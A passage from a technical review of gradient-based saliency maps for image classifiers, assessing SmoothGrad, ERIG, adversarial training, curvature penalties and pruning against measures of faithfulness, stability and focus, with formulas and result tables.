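For the function $|x|$ at $x = 0.1\sigma$, with Gaussian changes to the input, the true gradient has an infidelity of $1.70\sigma^2$, and SmoothGrad halves this to $0.85\sigma^2$. But an attribution of zero would get $0.86\sigma^2$, so SmoothGrad's infidelity is lower mainly because it predicts almost no change. For any input change smaller than $0.1\sigma$, the true gradient predicts the change in output exactly, while SmoothGrad misses 92% of it.

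Yeh and colleagues also prove a general result. Smoothing multiplies the average infidelity of the nearby maps by at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

$C_1$ is small if the model responds similarly to $I$ at all nearby inputs but the maps' predictions there have large errors. $C_2$ is small if the errors of the nearby maps point in different directions and cancel in the average. If $C_1$ is 0.04, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when $C_2$ is below 0.6. The formula makes sense only if $C_1$ is below 0.25, although the paper allows values up to 0.71.

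These conditions describe a model that behaves smoothly but has noisy maps, not one with a real bend at the input. The comparison is also with the average map nearby, so averaging could worsen a map that was unusually good at $x$ itself.

Their stability theorem has the same limitation. The max-sensitivity of the smoothed map at $x$ can't exceed the average max-sensitivity of the original map at nearby points, but it can exceed the original map's max-sensitivity at $x$ itself. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = |x|$ is constant within a radius of $0.1\sigma$ around $x = 2\sigma$, while the SmoothGrad map changes by up to 0.012.

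Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad usually improved both measures. The table shows each value before and after smoothing. They tested the input gradient by replacing the image with a noisy baseline, and the other two methods by removing square patches, so infidelity values are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Data | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Digits | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
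| Gradient times input | Digits | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| Gradient times input | CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Gradient times input | ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | Digits | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | CIFAR-10 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | ImageNet | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

The gains in stability from smoothing are convincing because every map had length 1 before the comparison. Smoothing also reduced infidelity by a large amount on digits, but only slightly on ImageNet. A map designed to minimise infidelity for square patches reached an infidelity of 0.04 on ImageNet, and smoothing brought the other maps very little closer to that. However, the map with the 0.04 score had a max-sensitivity of 1.33, the worst of any method on ImageNet.

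A small experiment with people gives another reason for caution. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures that showed a bird or a frog next to a caption. One classifier relied on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps and guessed which half the classifier had used. They were right 47% of the time with input gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, a difference of one answer out of 32 per method. SmoothGrad had lowered the infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people still did no better than chance.

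A map designed to minimise infidelity for this task raised the accuracy to 88%. But its perturbations removed one half of the picture at a time, so it was designed around almost the same question that the participants had to answer.

### An older test that found no benefit

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Hooker and colleagues, introduced a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The test removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in a data set, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls. Retraining ensures that the fall is not just a reaction to unfamiliar images, which is a known weakness of the deletion test.

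SmoothGrad did no better than a single map in this test, and sometimes did worse, despite the extra computation. Two variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance over the noisy copies. For each feature with gradient $g$, the three quantities are related by

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[g]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

SmoothGrad uses only the average gradient $\mathbb{E}[g]$, so a feature whose gradient keeps changing sign gets a score near zero. For $|x|$ at $0.1\sigma$, SmoothGrad gives 0.08, while SmoothGrad-Squared gives 1 and VarGrad gives 0.99. If the network responds strongly to a pixel but in a direction that depends on the surroundings, the variants still show that strong response, which SmoothGrad averages away. This may be why the variants did so well, but Hooker and colleagues didn't settle the question.

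ROAR also has flaws. According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), the new classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. It is also a different model from the one the map describes. If two pixels contain the same information and the original network uses only one, a correct map marks that one, but the new classifier can learn to use the other. Accuracy then stays high, so the correct map scores poorly.

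### Measuring what the blur removes

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat smoothing as a substitution of one model for another, and try to measure how much it changes. Their measure of a map's complexity, expected frequency, is high if the scores alternate over short distances. They replace the scores by their ranks, find how much of the variation occurs at each spatial frequency $\omega$ and take the average frequency:

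$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the variation at that frequency. They define the loss of faithfulness as the squared difference between the gradients of the original model and the substitute $\tilde{f}$, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde{f}) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x) \rVert^2\, dx$$

The substitute isn't available for most attribution methods, so the change in expected frequency is reported instead. The table shows averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

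| Network | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 27% |
| Same design with softplus ($\beta = 0.9$) | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3% |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 6% |
| ViT | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.5% |

SmoothGrad made a large difference only to the small ReLU network. Its effect on the others was modest, perhaps partly because the ranks give faint variation in the background as much weight as strong variation on the object.

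The results show how much fine detail smoothing removes, but not whether that detail was worth keeping. The input gradient has a perfect gap of zero by definition, even at a point where the function is flat and the gradient misses a feature that matters. The reported gap can also be zero for two very different maps. Moving a bright patch from the dog to the book leaves the expected frequency nearly unchanged, and Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage.

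This is why their conclusion doesn't contradict that of Yeh and colleagues. SmoothGrad can predict the effect of large changes better than the gradient does while moving further away from the gradient.

### Smoothing the weights instead of the input

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), which Myana and colleagues proposed, reduces noise without noisy copies. Like Integrated Gradients, it follows a path from a baseline to the input. At step $k$ of the path the output changes by $\delta f_k$, and the method divides this change among the features:

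$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\, \delta f_k, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at that step. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread. Integrated Gradients, by comparison, uses weights roughly proportional to $g_i$, and IDGI uses weights proportional to $g_i^2$.

Among all weights that keep the average squared gradient, $\sum_i w_i g_i^2$, above a threshold, the formula selects those with the highest entropy. The entropy term in the name therefore spreads the score over more features, which is the opposite of favouring a map with low attribution entropy. Any focus in the map comes from the gradients.

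The balance between the two depends on the size of the gradients. The table shows the weight of the first of four pixels when its gradient is three times that of the others.

| Gradients | Integrated Gradients | IDGI | ERIG, $\tau = 0.3$ | ERIG, $\tau = 3$ | ERIG, $\tau = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

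Dividing every gradient by 10 doesn't affect the other two methods, but at $\tau = 3$ it makes the ERIG weights almost equal, so the right temperature depends on the units of the output and the pixels.

Myana and colleagues prove a limit on how far the map can change when the input moves by a small amount $\eta$. Suppose the output changes at most $L_f$ times as fast as the input, the gradient changes at most $L_g$ times as fast, and the path has length $|\Gamma|$. Two things can change the map. The output can change differently along the new path, which contributes at most

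$$\left(L_f + \tfrac{1}{2} L_g |\Gamma|\right) \lVert \eta \rVert$$

The weights can also change. A point a fraction $t$ of the way along the path moves by $t\lVert\eta\rVert$, so the squared gradients there change by at most about $2 L_f L_g t \lVert\eta\rVert$. The weights change by at most $1/(2\tau)$ times that. Multiplying by the fastest possible change in output along the path, $L_f |\Gamma|$, and averaging over $t$ gives

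$$\frac{L_f^2 L_g |\Gamma|}{2\tau}\, \lVert \eta \rVert$$

A higher temperature shrinks only the second term. We can't use the bound to choose a temperature, because it is lowest when $\tau$ is infinite and every feature gets the same score. It also doesn't apply directly to a ReLU network, where $L_g$ is infinite. Myana and colleagues apply it to a Gaussian-blurred version of the network, which is the function whose gradient SmoothGrad estimates, but they compute the maps on the original network.

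They therefore chose the temperature $\tau$ by testing values from 0.001 to 1,000. The maps did best on faithfulness tests and overlap with the object at intermediate temperatures. They were much less stable below $\tau = 3$, and stability levelled off above it. The noise measure, LINV, kept improving as $\tau$ rose, so choosing $\tau$ by LINV alone would lead to a map with no information. They settled on $\tau = 3$.

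### How much of the improvement is scale?

Myana and colleagues tested their own method against SmoothGrad and four other path methods. The table gives some of their results for ResNet101. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The insertion test restores pixels in order of their scores and records how fast the model's confidence rises, so a higher value is better. Lower is better in the other columns.

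| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.175 | 12.5 |
| IDGI | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

ERIG is 116 times better than the next-best method, IDGI, on max-sensitivity. It is only 12 times better than the next-best method on relative input stability, which is Blur Integrated Gradients, and 17.5 times better than IDGI. The lead over IDGI shrinks because relative input stability divides by the size of the map, and IDGI's attribution scores must be roughly 6.6 times larger than ERIG's.

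ERIG's lead over Integrated Gradients falls from a factor of about 8,000 to 28, so the paper's headline claim of up to four orders of magnitude of improvement mostly reflects smaller scores. On ViT, ERIG leads the next-best method in relative input stability by a factor of only 1.4.

Spreading a score over more values reduces the map's length even if the total stays the same. A total of 1 on a single value gives a map of length 1, but the same total spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph gives a length of 0.0026. Any change in the total then changes the map by a proportionally smaller amount.

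Even relative input stability may overstate how stable ERIG's maps are. Suppose a map changes from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to $(0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$, which is 46% of its length. If we add 10 to every score in both maps, the ranking changes in the same way, but the relative change falls to 1.6%. A large constant part makes a map look stable even though its informative part is no more stable than before.

Most of ERIG's score is probably spread almost evenly across the pixels, with the visible pattern in small differences on top. On ResNet101, its LINV of 16.8 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. If the output changes by 1 along the path, an equal share for each of the 50,176 pixels would be $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or 5,000 times that standard deviation.

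It would also explain why Myana and colleagues found that ERIG's pictures had the lowest attribution entropy of any method, even though ERIG spreads its weights. If software stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes black and the highest white, it removes the part that all the scores share. The weights $(0.255, 0.248, 0.248, 0.248)$ have more than 99.9% of the maximum entropy, but after stretching they become $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, which has an entropy of zero.

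Myana and colleagues also searched for harmful changes to the image, and ERIG was again the most stable. On ResNet101, however, the search gave ERIG a relative instability of 1.03, slightly below the 1.07 from random changes. A successful search should do at least as much damage as random noise. This search tried to lower the cosine similarity between the original and new maps, but that similarity barely changes when a constant part dominates both. Comparing pixel rankings before and after each change would avoid the problems of scale and of a constant part.

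ERIG and IDGI perform almost equally on the faithfulness tests, which use only the order of the scores. Both methods use squared gradients, which may matter more than the entropy term. The comparison also somewhat favored ERIG, because Myana and colleagues chose its temperature after a sweep on similar measures but ran SmoothGrad at its standard settings.

### What the same results show about SmoothGrad

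SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all six image classifiers. On ResNet101, it scored 0.18, compared with 0.40 for Integrated Gradients. These scores don't isolate the effect of averaging, because the table has no result for the unsmoothed input gradient.

In an additional experiment, Myana and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, using 10 noisy copies with 20 steps per path instead of one path of 200 steps. Max-sensitivity improved on all six classifiers, but relative input stability improved only on the three transformers and got worse on the other three. On ResNet101, for example, max-sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.28, while relative input stability worsened from 30 to 141. The shorter paths may have contributed, but the pattern is consistent with SmoothGrad shrinking the attribution scores by a larger factor than it reduces their variation.

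SmoothGrad does better when a test adds up the scores over whole regions. With FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures, researchers can remove one body part at a time and compare the fall in the output with the total score on that part. On a scale from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad got 0.71 on VGG-16 and 0.78 on ViT, compared with 0.67 and 0.65 for Integrated Gradients. On ResNet50 it did slightly worse, with 0.55 against 0.59. A SmoothGrad map can therefore show reasonably well which part of a bird matters, even if it is a poor guide to individual pixels.

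Cancellation between positive and negative gradients may help explain the difference. Myana and colleagues tested a version of ERIG that gives each weight the sign of its gradient, so a pixel's contributions cancel if its gradient keeps changing sign along the path. On ResNet101, overlap with the object rose from 0.16 to 0.25, but the insertion score fell from 0.49 to 0.31 and the deletion score worsened from 0.33 to 0.70. The other five classifiers showed the same pattern. Cancellation removed much of the score outside the object but also removed pixels the model responds to.

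## Does training a smoother model give better maps?

SmoothGrad's map is the gradient of a blurred version of the model that makes the predictions. The alternative is to train a smoother model, use it for the predictions, and explain it with its plain gradient, so that the map is exactly the gradient of the model in use.

Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training, which engineers developed to protect classifiers from small malicious changes to their inputs. At each step, the procedure looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ most, then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered input:

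$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, so the adversary may change every pixel by up to the limit $\epsilon$. The objective involves only predictions, so it was surprising that the gradient maps of these models also looked much cleaner.

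### Robust models and maps that resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for the reason in linear classifiers. They define robustness at an image as the straight-line distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. If the prediction is the sign of $w \cdot x$, this distance is

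$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The gradient map of this classifier is $w$, so the same expression also measures how closely the map resembles the image. Etmann and colleagues call this resemblance alignment. For a two-pixel image $(0.8, 0.6)$, a classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ has a robustness of 0.8. Weights equal to the image, $(0.8, 0.6)$, give a robustness of 1, the highest possible for this image.

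A similar equality holds for ReLU networks without bias terms, if one estimates the distance from a linear approximation and takes the gradient of the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival. With bias terms, alignment is only part of an upper limit on robustness.

Etmann and colleagues made networks more robust by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, not by training on altered images. They trained 16 digit classifiers and fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet with penalties of different strengths. On both datasets, the more robust networks had a higher median alignment, although the rise levelled off for digits. Within a single network, robustness and alignment were closely correlated across digits but showed no visible correlation across ImageNet photographs. The link between networks is therefore little help in predicting how well the map of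 a particular photograph will align.

High alignment is also a doubtful sign of a good explanation. A method that redraws the input, as guided backpropagation partly does, will have high alignment whatever the network has learned. Correctly marking evidence can even lower a map's alignment. In an image of a handwritten 3, the gap on the left is evidence for a 3, but its pixels are black, so their values are zero and they add nothing to $w \cdot x$. Any nonzero score on the gap increases the map's norm and therefore lowers the alignment.

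### Why a limit on each pixel favours few features

In the two-pixel example, the classifier that uses one pixel becomes the harder one to fool if the adversary faces a limit on each pixel instead of on the total distance. The smallest change per pixel that flips the prediction is $|w \cdot x|$ divided by $\lVert w \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. This is 0.8 for the weights $(1, 0)$ but only 0.71 for $(0.8, 0.6)$, because the adversary can exploit every pixel with a non-zero weight.

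Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out what this does to a one-layer model during training. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the ordinary loss is $g(-y\, w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. The worst change moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which turns the loss into

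$$g\left(\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y\, w \cdot x\right)$$

They then calculated the average change in the weights during one training step. Let $a_i$ be the average of $y x_i$ after centring the feature, which measures how strongly feature $i$ goes with the label. If the feature is independent of the others within each class and its weight is not zero, then

$$\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta w_i] \le \bar{g}' \left(\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\, a_i - \epsilon\right)$$

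where $\bar{g}'$ is the average slope of $g$ and can't be negative. With a budget of 0.1, a positive weight on a feature of strength 0.05 shrinks on average by at least $0.05\,\bar{g}'$. A feature of strength 0.5 can still gain weight. Ordinary training has $\epsilon = 0$, so it lacks this pressure on weak features. The theorem covers single steps and doesn't identify the final weights.

In a one-layer model, a feature with no weight gets no score from Integrated Gradients, so sparse weights give sparse maps.

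A second theorem connects adversarial training with stability. For the same models, the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus the largest total absolute Integrated Gradients score between $x$ and any allowed altered input $x'$. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that training for stable explanations is equivalent to adversarial training. But the theorem applies Integrated Gradients to the loss, with $x'$ as the baseline, and doesn't measure how much the map of the model's output changes. They justify substituting the first quantity for the second only by intuition.

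Experiments tested whether the gain in focus extends to deep networks, and compared adversarial training with $\ell_1$ regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table gives the rise in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps and the fall in accuracy, both relative to ordinary training.

| Data | Model | Adversarial: Gini | Adversarial: accuracy | $\ell_1$: Gini | $\ell_1$: accuracy |
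|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | +0.06 | −0.8% | +0.004 | −0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | +0.06 | −4.7% | +0.008 | −3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | +0.081 | −0.57% | +0.022 | −1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | Logistic regression | +0.06 | −2.5% | +0.06 | −2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | Logistic regression | +0.17 | −0.9% | +0.15 | −0.1% |

For logistic regression, $\ell_1$ regularisation does almost as well, as the theory predicts. It hardly helps in the convolutional networks, so Chalasani and colleagues infer that the focus of those maps doesn't depend on sparse weights. Their theory can't explain this because it covers only one layer.

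### A theorem for two-layer networks

In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units. The idea is easiest to see for a small budget, where the most an adversary can raise the output is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} f(x + \delta) - f(x) \approx \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

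The gradients $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ both have length 1, but the absolute values of their entries sum to 1 and 2, respectively. A penalty on this sum is therefore lower for the focused gradient, while a penalty on length is the same for both.

Lunk and colleagues prove that, in the limit, training selects among the classifiers with the lowest achievable average loss. It picks one that minimises

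$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1\, \mu(x)\, dx + \alpha\, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

where $\mu$ is the density of the data. The second term measures complexity, as the smallest amount of squared weight with which a very wide two-layer network can represent $f$. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to $\lVert w \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2$, a combination that statisticians already use to obtain sparse weights.

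The theorem has demanding assumptions. It assumes two classes with continuous densities and data that can occur everywhere in the input domain. The number of training examples $n$ and the number of hidden units go to infinity while the budget goes to zero, but not too quickly. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, has to shrink at the same rate as the budget. The training objective is a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard form only for special losses, which don't include the usual cross-entropy.

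The theorem describes a limit that may only be approached with a very large number of examples. Lunk and colleagues suggest a budget of $\epsilon = n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.01 for a million examples. At that size, $(\ln n)^{3/2}/(\epsilon\sqrt{n})$, one of the terms that must vanish, is still about 5. The theorem therefore identifies a tendency but gives no guarantee for a network of realistic size.

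Lunk and colleagues note that the penalty favours a gradient of exactly zero at many data points and sparse gradients at the rest, near the decision boundary. Where the gradient is zero, the map is blank even if a feature matters, as in the one-variable example of Sundararajan and colleagues. In practice the gradients are tiny instead of zero, and software that rescales each map to full brightness hides how small they are.

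The experiments go beyond the theorem to ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, where larger budgets gave gradients with a smaller absolute sum and more entries near zero. Shrinking all the gradients would produce both results even if their pattern stayed the same. Hoyer sparsity is better evidence because it ignores scale. It is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. It also rose with the budget. Weight decay alone had little effect. Training against an adversary with a limit on straight-line distance also had little effect, and slightly lowered the Hoyer sparsity. This agrees with the theory and with the two-pixel example.

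The effect is less impressive in the networks closest to the theorem's setting. In two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships, the maps' Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the theorem's objective. Gaussian noise of the same image size would score about 0.21.

Lunk and colleagues also computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The adversarially trained networks gave cleaner maps for these wrong classes too, so a clean map is not evidence that the class is present.

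### More focus and less accuracy

Bhusal and colleagues measured focus, stability, faithfulness and accuracy on the same networks. For each of three datasets they trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an extra smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map $A$ with a small Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}$, mixes the blurred maps with a learned 1×1 convolution and adds the result to the original:

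$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1 \times 1}(\mathcal{G}(A))$$

The block sits after the first convolutional or residual block and stays there during prediction, so it is part of the model, not the attribution method. Each table cell gives the values for normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing. Lower relative output stability is better.

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
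|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 |
| Gini index, input gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Gini index, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Relative output stability, input gradient | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
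| Relative output stability, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

On the two datasets of small images, adversarial training made the gradient maps much more focused. On ImageNette, the Gini index rose by only 0.02, while accuracy fell by more than 25 points.

Whether adversarial training makes maps more stable depends on the measure. Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged, then compared the maps before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more similar by SSIM, and smoothing helped further. But relative output stability got worse for every dataset and both methods. They regard this as a real drawback of adversarial training, since the maps fluctuate even though the logits barely change.

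The measure could produce that result by itself, because it divides by the change in the logits, which adversarial training tends to keep small. Suppose a normal network's map changes by 40% when its logits move by 0.2, a ratio of 2. For the same change to the image, a robust network's map might change by 20% while its logits move by 0.05, a ratio of 4. The robust network's score would be twice as bad even though its map changed half as much. The measure also penalizes focused maps, because many of their scores are close to zero. The rise from 11.0 to 13.1 on Fashion-MNIST may therefore be due more to focused maps and steady logits than to any new instability.

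Smoothing recovered about two thirds of the lost stability for gradients on Fashion-MNIST, but almost none on CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper reports 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, and the second would be better than normal training. Other filters gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter lowered the gradient's value to 10.0, better than normal training, but raised that of Integrated Gradients to 11.9, the worst of all.

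To test faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, a form of the deletion test that replaces removed pixels with a noisy estimate from their neighbours. Adversarial training improved the result in three of the six combinations of method and dataset, left one unchanged and slightly worsened two. The largest gain was from 0.42 to 0.49, for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10. However, these comparisons are between different networks, and a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels loses accuracy faster whichever pixels are removed. Testing each network with a random ranking of pixels would show how much this affects the results.

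### What readers preferred

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each participant saw maps from all three networks for 20 images, in random order and without knowing which network had produced each map. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
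|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is sufficient to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification, based on this explanation | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial network's, and 15% chose the normal network's. They described the normal maps as noisy and the adversarial ones as sharp but incomplete.

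The study is good evidence that people with technical training prefer the cleaner maps, although even the best ratings are only a little above neutral. It doesn't show that the participants understood the networks better, because nobody asked them to predict a network's behaviour or spot a wrong prediction.

The trust ratings are concerning. Participants apparently trusted the classifications more because the maps looked better, but the two networks they trusted more make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets used in the study. Those networks resist attacks much better, which might justify more trust in some settings, but participants could not see this in a map.

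### Lowering the curvature directly

Adversarial training affects curvature only indirectly. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) used their bound on the Hessian to choose three changes to training that reduce curvature. The first is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The second replaces ReLUs, which have a sharp bend, with softplus units that have a low $\beta$. The third adds the squared norm of the Hessian $H$ to the loss.

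Computing the Hessian of a network takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this with a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, because

$$\lVert H \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H v \rVert^2\right]$$

where the left-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of $H$. Differentiating the single number $v \cdot \nabla f(x)$ gives $Hv$, so each estimate needs only two backward passes.

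They trained 120 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of the three. The table compares a network with none of them to one with all three. It shows the correlation between an image's maps before and after adding noise to the image, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Method | Original network | Smoother network |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
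| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Correlation ignores scale, so smaller gradients can't account for the improvement. At moderate settings, the smoothing measures reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. Some weight decay even made the networks more accurate, and softplus with $\beta$ of 5 or 10 did about as well as the ReLU. Accuracy dropped only when one of the measures was very strong. These results are for random noise, not for perturbations found by a deliberate search.

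Low curvature doesn't make maps focused, since even a linear model can have noisy gradient maps. Lunk and colleagues found that weight decay barely changed Hoyer sparsity, which also suggests that focus and stability need different changes to training.

### Removing weights

Pruning simplifies a network by deleting its smallest weights. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette. They then pruned it over several rounds, each time resetting the remaining weights to their starting values and retraining. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% with up to 70% of the weights removed, compared with 84.2% for the full network.

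The Gini index peaked when about 10% of the weights had been removed for gradient maps, and about 20% for Integrated Gradients. Gradient maps scored best on ROAD at 20%. Integrated Gradients improved on ROAD only beyond 30% and scored best between 50% and 70%, where its maps looked noisier again, so its most focused maps were not its most faithful.

Suwal and colleagues also extracted the visual patterns that the network used to recognise parachutes. After light pruning, these were still mostly canopies against the sky, but from 30% pruning onwards they were increasingly mixed with unrelated textures and water. Accuracy hardly changed, so it did not show that the network had begun to use other evidence.

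The study didn't measure stability, and its baseline is weak. Bhusal and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-18 reached 96.3% on ImageNette, 12 points more than this study's unpruned network. Some of the benefit of pruning may come from the extra rounds of training.

### Explaining a different model

All these methods replace the model, so a cleaner map may only mean that the new model is easier to explain. On ImageNette, the fall in accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8% means that the normal and adversarially trained networks classify at least a quarter of the test images differently. Bhusal and colleagues compared maps only on images that all three networks classified correctly, which leaves out those images.

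The usual reply is that people will use the retrained model, so its gradient map, unlike a SmoothGrad map, describes the right model. This is a good reply if the developers can choose the model and the loss of accuracy is acceptable. Lunk and colleagues' theorem gives it some support, since in the limit training selects a more focused classifier from equally good ones.

Training a real network to be smoother lowers its accuracy, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the budget. On CIFAR-10, Chalasani and colleagues used a budget of 1.0, which must mean one of the 255 brightness steps, because on a scale from 0 to 1 it would allow any image. The Gini index of Integrated Gradients rose by 0.08 and accuracy fell by 0.6%. Bhusal and colleagues used the same network design with a budget about 25 times as large. Their Gini index rose by 0.10 and accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Lunk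 and colleagues also found that small budgets gave more focused gradients while keeping accuracy close to that of normal training. On ImageNette, however, accuracy fell severely even with a budget of one brightness step.

The reply fails when someone needs to explain a decision that a model has already made. If a bank's old model refused an applicant a loan, a clear map from the retrained model doesn't explain that refusal, even if the retrained model would have refused the loan too.

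## Can one map be focused, stable and faithful?

A map can be focused, stable and faithful at once if the model relies on the same few features at all nearby inputs. If the model relies on different features at nearby inputs, a map can't fully satisfy all three criteria.

### A conflict between two inputs

Suppose the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at one input and $(0, 1)$ at a close neighbour, as on either side of the tie in the max function. If we measure faithfulness by the squared distance from the gradient, we can look for the two maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ that minimise

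$$\lVert M_1 - (1, 0) \rVert^2 + \lVert M_2 - (0, 1) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M_1 - M_2 \rVert^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of stability. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$M_1 = \left(\frac{1 + \lambda}{1 + 2\lambda},\; \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda}\right)$$

and $M_2$ has the same two scores in reverse order.

| $\lambda$ | First map | Second map | Total squared error | Squared difference between maps | Attribution entropy |
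|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.92, 0.08) | (0.08, 0.92) | 0.03 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 2/3) | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.91 | 0.005 | 0.69 |

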